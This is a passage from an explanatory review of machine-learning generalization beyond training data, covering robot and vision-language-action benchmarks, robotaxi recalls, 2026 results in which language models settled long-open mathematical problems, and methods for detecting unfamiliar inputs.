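The comparison may favour docking, because the molecules were selected using docking. But it shows that AlphaFold 3's confidence in a pose is a poor guide to whether the molecule binds at all. The earlier test couldn't reveal this weakness because all the Mac1 ligands in it did bind.

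For most of these targets, 40–50% of the molecules that docking or Boltz-2 ranked highest were active. That is a good result for a laboratory that will test them all, since each mistake wastes only the time and money needed to make and test a molecule. The same error rate would be unacceptable if nobody checked the predictions, for example if a company relied on a model alone to rule out side effects from a drug binding to the wrong protein.

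Testing only the top-ranked candidates doesn't reveal good ones that the model ranked too low. For example, when ALIGNN was trained without hydrogen compounds, it predicted formation energies for them that were too high, though its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values. It could therefore rank hydrogen compounds roughly correctly among themselves. In a list with other materials, however, they would all look less stable than they are, and a laboratory that tested only the top of the list might never discover the mistake. The three drug searches partly guarded against this by also testing molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores.

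## Robots and vehicles in unfamiliar conditions

A robot's errors change what it sees next, whereas a weather model's errors don't affect the weather. If a robot arm reaches slightly too far to the left, its next camera image may show a view that never occurred in training, and its next movement starts from that position. The consequences can also be worse than in a laboratory, where researchers can discard a bad prediction about a molecule. Robots fail in real time and may do irreversible damage, according to *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (Arriaga, Adam and colleagues, 2025).

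### How small errors grow

In imitation learning, developers record an expert doing a task and train a model to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the task takes T steps, and the model chooses wrongly with probability e at each step in situations like those recorded. If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the model makes eT mistakes on average.

In the worst case, a mistake takes the robot into a situation the expert never got into, and the robot then does everything wrong until the end. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most e, so

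expected cost ≤ eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a slightly looser limit, eT², which also holds when some steps are harder than others and e is the average error rate. With e = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, eT is 0.1 wrong steps and eT² is 10. About 10% of runs contain a mistake under either assumption, and the difference comes entirely from what happens after the first mistake. A held-out test on the expert's recordings measures only e, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

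The larger figure is a limit rather than a forecast, because robots often recover. Developers can also train them to. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the model act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, adding those answers to the training data and repeating the process. The error rate e then refers to the model's own situations, and the limit becomes roughly

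expected cost ≤ ueT

where u is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the limit in the example is 0.3. If the robot has dropped a glass, even the expert can't recover, and u can be as large as T.

Pomerleau used a less laborious form of correction for his road-following network. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of steering back to it. He shifted the recorded images to look as if the vehicle had strayed, and calculated the steering that would return it. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because the model practises in situations that its own actions lead to. But neither corrections nor practice help much with a condition they don't include, such as a new camera position.

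### Robots that follow instructions

Until about 2021, robots used large language and vision models mainly to recognise objects and interpret requests, while a separate, hand-engineered controller moved the robot, according to Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) in *Foundation Models in Robotics*. A vision-language-action model does both jobs. It receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and outputs movements.

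*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The company started with a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text, and added a smaller network that produces movements. On most of the company's robots, the model plans one second of movement, carries out the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and then plans again from new images. It is trained to make the recorded actions more probable, which is a form of imitation learning. The recordings also include failed attempts, labelled for quality, and cases where a person stepped in to correct the robot, so they cover more than smooth demonstrations by experts.

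### Changing one condition at a time

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took models that did well on it and changed one condition at a time. These are the success rates of three of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
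| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Position of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

The last row is the closest to the worst case in the imitation bound. The objects and task are the same, but the arm starts in a different position, as it might after earlier mistakes. π0 failed more than nine times out of ten in this condition.

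A second camera on the robot's wrist helps with some of the other changes. When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of trials, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. With the main camera blacked out, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but badly when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides evidence that the difficulty lies in reaching the object as well as finding it. Its model received the target's correct location from the simulator, but changing the layout still reduced its success rate from 88.6% to 67.3%. A new camera position reduced the rate to 9.8%, while changes in lighting,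 background and image noise each reduced it by less than two percentage points.

The good results for reworded instructions are partly misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions will still appear robust to rewording if it can infer the task from the scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked models to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had always been to pick up the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models often carried out the original task instead.

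Newer models still have many of these problems. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested seven of them with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The most successful model, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%. These averages weight every disturbance equally, so they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen, where some disturbances may be rare.

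On average, models kept only 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view. They kept 48% when commands were delayed and 70% when commands were lost, perhaps because a delayed movement responds to a scene that has since changed. Some disturbances affected certain models far more than others. Under the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2% of its normal success rate and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Distracting text in the instruction reduced the success of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, while the other five models kept at least 60% of theirs. Unusual text can therefore disrupt OpenVLA-OFT even on tasks where it doesn't need the instruction.

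Tests on physical robots show similar weaknesses. In *RobustVLA* (2025), a policy that could put a cup next to a plate failed when the instruction was to place it gently "by the side of the dish". Small errors in movement also led to large failures later in the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained robots with cameras in several positions, then tested them with cameras in new ones. On a task with headphones and a stand, which requires precise alignment, the robots succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. Training that encouraged the same movements from different viewpoints raised this to 14. With this training, they succeeded in all 30 trials of an easier task with a laptop lid.

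### Familiar skills in new combinations

*Same Scene, Different Task*, from October 2026, tests whether robots can recombine skills. It uses four released models adapted to LIBERO. They were trained to put a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, for example, but never a wine bottle on a stove.

| Model | Six trained combinations | Five new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |
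| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |

When a model completed the wrong task, it was almost always a task from training that had the same object or destination as the requested one. In one trial, π0.5 correctly picked up the wine bottle but put it on the rack instead of at the requested destination.

The researchers suspect that the models use the image instead of the instruction. To study this, they trained models to put coloured cubes on coloured plates, using only demonstrations in which the cube and plate were the same colour. A model could then choose the right plate from the colour of the cube in its gripper, just as the image-recognition networks described earlier could name a digit's colour by recognising the digit.

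A proposed remedy called CRAFT pairs recorded images with instructions that call for new combinations of recorded skills. No recording shows the right movements for such a pair, but other recordings show the skill the robot needs next, such as placing something on a green plate. CRAFT trains the model's internal description of that skill so that it would also produce the correct movements in one of those recordings.

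With either ordinary training or CRAFT, a real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours. With new combinations, it succeeded in 9 of 60 trials after ordinary training and 43 of 60 after CRAFT. No one demonstrated the new combinations, so the original recordings already contained much of the information the robot needed. In a simulated task with three skills in a row, though, CRAFT succeeded on only 32% to 63% of new combinations, depending on the model. These figures are probably a little high for every method, because the researchers chose the version of each model that scored best on the new combinations. CRAFT also assumes that the skills always come in the same order.

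### Robots in homes they have never seen

The strongest evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar conditions comes from their developers. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training, and it followed them much more reliably than earlier versions did. It also did better at instructions that contradicted its training, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, which a model could not follow by relying on the image alone.

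In another experiment, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a large two-armed robot, although all its laundry training had come from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. The model succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with that robot. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas the operators in the training data had often tilted the gripper.

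The robot model π0.7 needed help with longer unfamiliar tasks. It couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The developers then used such coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with that model's instructions as with a person's.

Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data made π0.7 clearly worse at new short tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on images, where new combinations helped more than extra examples of old ones. It also weakens Arriaga and colleagues' argument that the data needed to cover many tasks, places and partners at once will grow too fast to collect, because a robot that can recombine what it has learned doesn't need an example of every combination.

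π0.7 often succeeded in more than 90% of trials on familiar tasks and in 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. Its developers also acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain related behaviour that nobody deliberately collected. Similar kitchen appliances, for instance, appeared in some of the videos of people and in outside datasets.

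Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes it had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, partly finished tasks earned nothing and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the model on the same three chores elsewhere. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), though in a very large dataset that could still be many examples.

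These successes are compatible with the failures on LIBERO. Developers had fine-tuned the LIBERO models on a small set of tasks and scenes, whereas π0.7 had no extra training for its tests. Narrow fine-tuning may have damaged an ability the models already had. In the cube experiment, π0.5 had a success rate of 8.4% on new combinations after all of its weights were fine-tuned, and 46.3% after a lighter method that changes fewer of them. Both versions succeeded every time on the trained combinations. However, the lighter method made little difference to π0 and GR00T N1.7, so damage from fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

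The question matters in practice because customers still fine-tune these models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data, adapt the company's latest model and run the result on their robots. Customers can't assume that the adapted model will handle new situations as well as the original.

### Driving systems on public roads

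Driverless cars have encountered far more unusual situations than any household robot. They combine learned models with rules written by engineers, so a crash isn't necessarily caused by a model's failure to extrapolate. Recall reports filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, help separate the causes.

The clearest example of an unfamiliar combination is from Phoenix in December 2023, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup that was being towed facing backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in its recall report that the software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't moving in the direction it faced. Pickups and tow trucks are common, but pickups are rarely towed this way. The report doesn't establish whether more examples in training would have prevented the error. The second collision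 illustrates a risk of running one model in a whole fleet, since every vehicle is prone to the same errors.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was designed to leave the lane after one. The situation was rare, but much of the harm came from this design decision about what to do after a crash. The robotaxi's first response also created the conditions that made pulling over so dangerous. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

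In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past school buses stopped with flashing lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported around 20 violations that autumn, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. A lack of examples is unlikely to explain these errors, because school buses make such stops every school day.

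Sensors can fail as well. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. If a camera image doesn't show the person ahead, better training can teach the system to slow down but can't recover the missing information.

Overall, Waymo's safety record is very good. By September 2025, its vehicles had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had around 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. There is less evidence about deaths. US drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 1.5 over the distance Waymo had driven, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

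A driving system can be safer than people on average and still handle rare situations badly. Suppose 5% of human crashes happen in unusual situations, and a driving system has ten times as many crashes as people do in those situations but 90% fewer in all others. For every 100 human crashes, the system would have 0.1 × 95 + 10 × 5 = 59.5, or about 40% fewer overall.

Waymo's figures also depend on where its cars drive. Arriaga and colleagues noted in 2025 that the most advanced driving systems operate in only a few places. An operator can avoid many unfamiliar conditions by keeping its cars within an approved area and set of conditions (its operational design domain). The crash rate therefore reflects both the software and these restrictions, and it is weaker evidence about how the software would drive in a city with different roads or weather.

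## Language models that reason, and discoveries beyond the data

In 2026, language models settled several mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Nobody knew the answers, so they can't have been in the training data. These results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that models fail outside their training region. They also come from the kind of model that *The Novelty Horizon H_N* describes as incapable of genuine discovery.

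### A claim of impossibility

According to *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, a language model can't reliably do a task if any of these conditions holds:

- The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't contain.
- It concerns theories, events or measurements that first became available after the training data end.

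Making a model larger, giving it more data or prompting it better shouldn't get it past this horizon. The paper exempts hybrid systems, such as a language model that uses a physics simulator for its calculations.

The evidence comes from a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. For comparison with real measurements from an earlier study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote programs to simulate them, once with only the circuit's normal voltages and currents and once with the full experimental procedure. In a parallel test, it wrote the simulated measurements directly instead of writing a program.

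None of the simulated data resembled the real data. Even with the full procedure, the simulated data had far too many extreme values, and its voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves much like an ordinary resistor.

The paper also compares each resistance value with the voltage divided by the current. The typical difference was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and 0.00000000000000005 ohms in the simulated data. But the simulation programs calculated the resistance by dividing the voltage by the current, so the difference would be zero, apart from rounding, however noisy the two measurements were. The comparison therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model can't treat voltage and current as separate, noisy measurements.

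The low voltages may also simply result from the resistance assumed for the short circuit. The program written with the full procedure used resistances of 0.001 to 0.02 ohms, within the range the paper calls typical. Even at 0.02 ohms, the voltage reaches 0.3 volts only if the current reaches 15 amperes. An engineer could have made the same assumption, but the study didn't have an engineer write a simulation for comparison.

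The study also asserts that the circuit lies outside the convex hull without computing the hull or settling which space to measure in. Since almost every new input is outside the hull in high dimensions, the same reasoning would imply that many tasks language models do well are beyond the horizon. And because the circuit supposedly meets all three conditions, the experiment can't show which of them caused the failure. It does support a narrower warning that numbers this model invented were no substitute for measuring this circuit.

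### Three results from 2026

New theorems are a direct test of the third condition, because a theorem that nobody has proved becomes available only after the model's training.

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume around each point. If this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends two distant points to the same place either, and that another polynomial map reverses it.

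In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this with pen and paper, but finding the map is much harder. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that a constant determinant could require about 1,300 quantities to equal zero at once, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He therefore has good reason to think that a brute-force search would probably never have found the map.

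Little is known about how the model found the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, found it unclear how the model had reached the map, so in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* he worked out how someone could have found a counterexample without AI.

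The unit distance problem is better documented. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

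OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a separate program for searching through proof strategies. The company ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it solved this one.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and comments on the model's written reasoning. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with another AI tool. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, noticed that the model had spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and worked methodically once it reached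 the right one. The public can't examine this process fully because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the reasoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

In October 2026, another OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis was that, for some positive number c, every algorithm needs at least about e^(cn) steps in the worst case. The model found an algorithm that needs roughly e^(n/√log n) steps, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Because √log n grows without limit, this is eventually fewer than e^(cn) for any positive c. But √log n is only about 3.7 when n is a million,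 so the result doesn't make large problems easy.

These results show that language models can discover things beyond their training data, but not that they can do so reliably. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the unit distance result doesn't reflect all the times an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof.

### Known steps in a new order

One explanation is that the models combined steps that mathematicians already knew. Tao rebuilt the Jacobian counterexample from school algebra and some standard theory. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic polynomial, and three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials never share a root, a small change can't turn one split into another,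 so the multiplication is reversible near every point but not overall. More surprisingly, a suitable slice of these inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

The unit distance proof also uses known tools. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi with whole numbers a and b. The model replaced these with richer number systems and let their degree, a measure of their complexity, grow without limit. Number theorists already knew how to build such systems, but few would have tried them here. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to choose one system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives essentially Erdős's original result this way, so there is no apparent reason to try more complicated ones. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but the idea seemed daunting and unlikely to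 work.

Wood believes a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it, and he expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

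Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint chooses between only two options, but it would have given more than one bit of information because it contradicted what almost everyone believed. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short.

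A later discovery shows how useful this first hint can be. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found a four-variable counterexample to that conjecture, which is related to the Jacobian conjecture, without human help after the first prompt. But the prompt stated that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. Given the four-variable result, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample with only three variables.

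The evidence fits well with the view that models recombine patterns from their training data. If recombination can settle a question that had been open for 80 years, it is enough for a good deal of discovery, contrary to *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, which accepts that models can recombine patterns but argues that discovery needs more. A new combination can also lie outside the convex hull of the old ones, as the blue square did.

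With hindsight, people could also describe most human proofs as known steps in a new order. Recombination becomes a testable explanation only if someone says in advance which results it can't reach. Gowers suggests proofs that need a long series of hints as candidates, but he expects AI systems to soon solve many problems that mathematicians won't be able to dismiss as easier than expected.

### Many attempts and a checker

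A system can also be far more reliable than the model inside it if it can check whether an answer is correct. With a perfect checker, the system needs only one correct attempt. Even if the model is wrong 999 times out of 1,000, 10,000 independent attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of including a correct answer.

Some of the 2026 discoveries came from systems like this. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI found that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's staff used separate copies of Claude Mythos to solve the unit distance problem, and one copy summarised the others' ideas and passed them on.

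But a checker can't help if the chance of a correct attempt is practically zero. Random guessing would almost certainly never produce the Jacobian counterexample, so the model must have narrowed the search considerably. Search with an outside checker also explains OpenAI's unit distance proof less well, because the model generated that proof in one go and mathematicians checked it afterwards. The model therefore had to evaluate its own ideas along the way.

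However, OpenAI tried many problems and announced the one that worked. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some. The successes therefore show what these systems can do but not how often they fail.

### Splitting a task into familiar steps

The third possibility is that the models generalize further than the claim allows. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested how much of this ability depends on the harness, the program around a model that controls what text the model receives in each call. In many harnesses, every call includes the full record of earlier steps, which grows until it no longer resembles anything in the training data.

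Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the text into short pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call and combines the answers. Each call gets a familiar kind of input, which the researchers call "locally in-distribution", even if the whole task is new. Similarly, in the soft-prompt experiment described earlier, skills that failed when combined in one call worked well when split across two.

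The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, both with and without a harness. They then tested it on longer versions:

| Benchmark | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 64 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
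| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 |

The plain model often scored higher than the harnesses on the short training tasks, but it improved less on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on long tasks closely followed scores on short ones. A developer who compared only the short-task scores would often have chosen the system that generalized worse.

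On MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, the model could write a program that worked at any length, so a simpler harness without extra calls also did well. OOLONG requires the model to understand and label many short passages, which code alone can't do. The extra calls helped there, and were about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones. Training also carried over between subjects. For example, a model trained to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

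The comparison somewhat favours the harness, because some test texts exceeded the plain model's normal input limit and the researchers had to extend it. They also count an input as in-distribution if the model can respond to it reasonably, without comparing it with the model's original training data. This makes the explanation partly circular, because any input the model handles well counts as familiar. Better evidence is that the code and instructions the model wrote at the top level on long tasks closely resembled those that had succeeded on short tasks.

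So a model and a program together can generalize much further than the model alone. The unit distance proof is better evidence about the model itself, which pursued an idea that an expert had considered and set aside. Shankar regards this as original. The three explanations are compatible. A model may need to go only slightly beyond its training data to produce one good attempt in a thousand, and a checker can find that attempt.

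### Answers that nobody can check in advance

Anyone can check a proof using only the statement and the proof itself, but checking a forecast of next week's weather requires waiting until next week, and checking a predicted measurement requires making it. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the same models would be at forecasting or at replacing experiments.

Generating more answers doesn't solve this problem. In the sine experiment, a checker with data from −π to π could reject every curve that missed the points, but it would accept both the sine and the ninth-degree polynomial, which have very different values at 3π. Generating 10,000 more curves would mostly produce more candidates that fit the data and differ elsewhere.

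Known laws can provide a partial check on a measurement, but they can't confirm it. The simulated circuit data obeyed Ohm's law more exactly than the real data did.

An imperfect checker also becomes less useful when correct answers are rare. Suppose one candidate answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 11 of the 1,000 candidates will pass, and only one of those will be right. A laboratory can test all 11, as chemists do with possible drugs, but a forecaster who has to issue a warning tonight can't test them first.

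*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested language models on scientific questions where they had to rely on experimental results. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. The model proposes a topic to investigate and designs a study, the program supplies a result based on the paper, and the model eventually draws conclusions. The models, all from 2025, explored only 26% to 35% of the topics in the papers.

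All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. This suggests that part of their success on older papers came from remembering the findings. The drop is weaker evidence that they can't reason about new science. Thirty papers is a small sample, the newer papers may have been harder, and developers don't always disclose exactly when their training data end. The exercise also rewards following the original researchers' approach, so a model could lose points for proposing a different but sensible study.

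In some runs, the program occasionally returned a plausible but false result. When asked about these results in isolation, many models did no better than chance at judging whether they were valid. During the exercise, models sometimes asked to repeat fewer than half of the studies with false results. This repeat rate isn't directly comparable to accuracy in isolation, because a model that never asks for a repeat catches no false results but also never questions a true one. The models asked for repeats much less often after true results than after false ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but not enough to replace a checker.

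## Detecting that an input lies outside the training data

When nobody can check an answer in time, the next best safeguard would be a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The fourth premise is that errors often come without such a warning. Developers can try to detect unfamiliar inputs using signals such as the model's confidence, disagreement between models and distance from the training data. Each signal relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. The signal can be very good when its assumption holds, but a test on familiar data doesn't show whether it does.

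### Confidence

A classifier computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = e^(fₖ(x)) / Σᵣ e^(fᵣ(x))

The simplest warning is a low value for the most probable class. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs make the classes harder to tell apart.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks become almost fully confident in their predictions when an input is far enough from the training data. A ReLU network's class scores eventually change at constant rates as an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. Suppose the score for "cat" rises by 3 per unit of distance and the score for "dog" by 2, both starting from zero. At a distance of 5 the gap is 5, and the confidence in "cat" is 99.3%.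 At a distance of 10 it is 99.995%. For almost every input, the confidence approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The theorem requires only that no two classes' scores have identical slopes in any of the network's linear pieces, which should be true of practically any normally trained network.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the problem farther from the training data. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence on these inputs is high. Networks built from radial basis functions don't have this problem, because their units respond only near particular training points. Far from the data, all their scores approach zero and every class gets about the same probability.

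Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. For images, confidence often falls instead, in line with the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found. Networks that also predicted the variance of their errors predicted a larger variance on less familiar images. The drift is compatible with the theorem because moving outwards along a ray makes the signals inside a ReLU network grow, while most of the unfamiliar images made them shrink.

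A fall in average confidence isn't enough to identify individual unfamiliar inputs, though. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers and found that a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They argue that confidence measures which known class fits best, not whether any class fits. A classifier for cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to tell the two animals apart. A familiar kind of photograph can also get low confidence because it shows several objects and more than one label is correct.

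### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task with some variation, such as different starting weights. If the models agree on the training data but that data doesn't determine their predictions elsewhere, those predictions will probably differ, so a high standard deviation among them can warn that an input lies outside the training data.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can often reveal that an input lies outside the training data. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble on small samples of ice, then tested it on larger samples and on liquid water. The atom on which the models disagreed most was also the farthest from the training data and the worst predicted.

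But models with the same design can also make the same mistake. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, to predict the energy of carbon crystals stretched or compressed by up to 10%. As the errors grew, the disagreement among members often levelled off or shrank. For diamond, most of the correct energies were more than one standard deviation from the average prediction. When the diamond was stretched, its predicted energy flattened out instead of rising. The networks may have agreed because they all used tanh units, whose outputs level off when their inputs are large.

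ReLU networks in an ensemble can agree for a similar reason. *Exactness at Inference* describes an ensemble trained on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. Outside the training range of r, the disagreement among members was only 9% of the ensemble's error, because every member continued in a straight line in much the same direction.

Combining models with different designs should reduce this risk. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the disagreement of such an ensemble and its force errors, and large errors almost never occurred where disagreement was low. The confidence score built into one model, Orb, had the same rank correlation but indicated moderate confidence in some forces that were wrong by more than 10 electronvolts per ångström. A correlation over many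 thousands of atoms can be high even if the score misses a few catastrophic errors.

Disagreement among models that fit the training data can become a less reliable warning of unfamiliar inputs as that data grows. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated its uncertainty from the range of weights that fitted the data. As they added more images of these three classes, that range narrowed and the estimate became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

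### Distance inside the model

A third approach measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. It assumes that the features preserve whatever makes the input new. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for chance.

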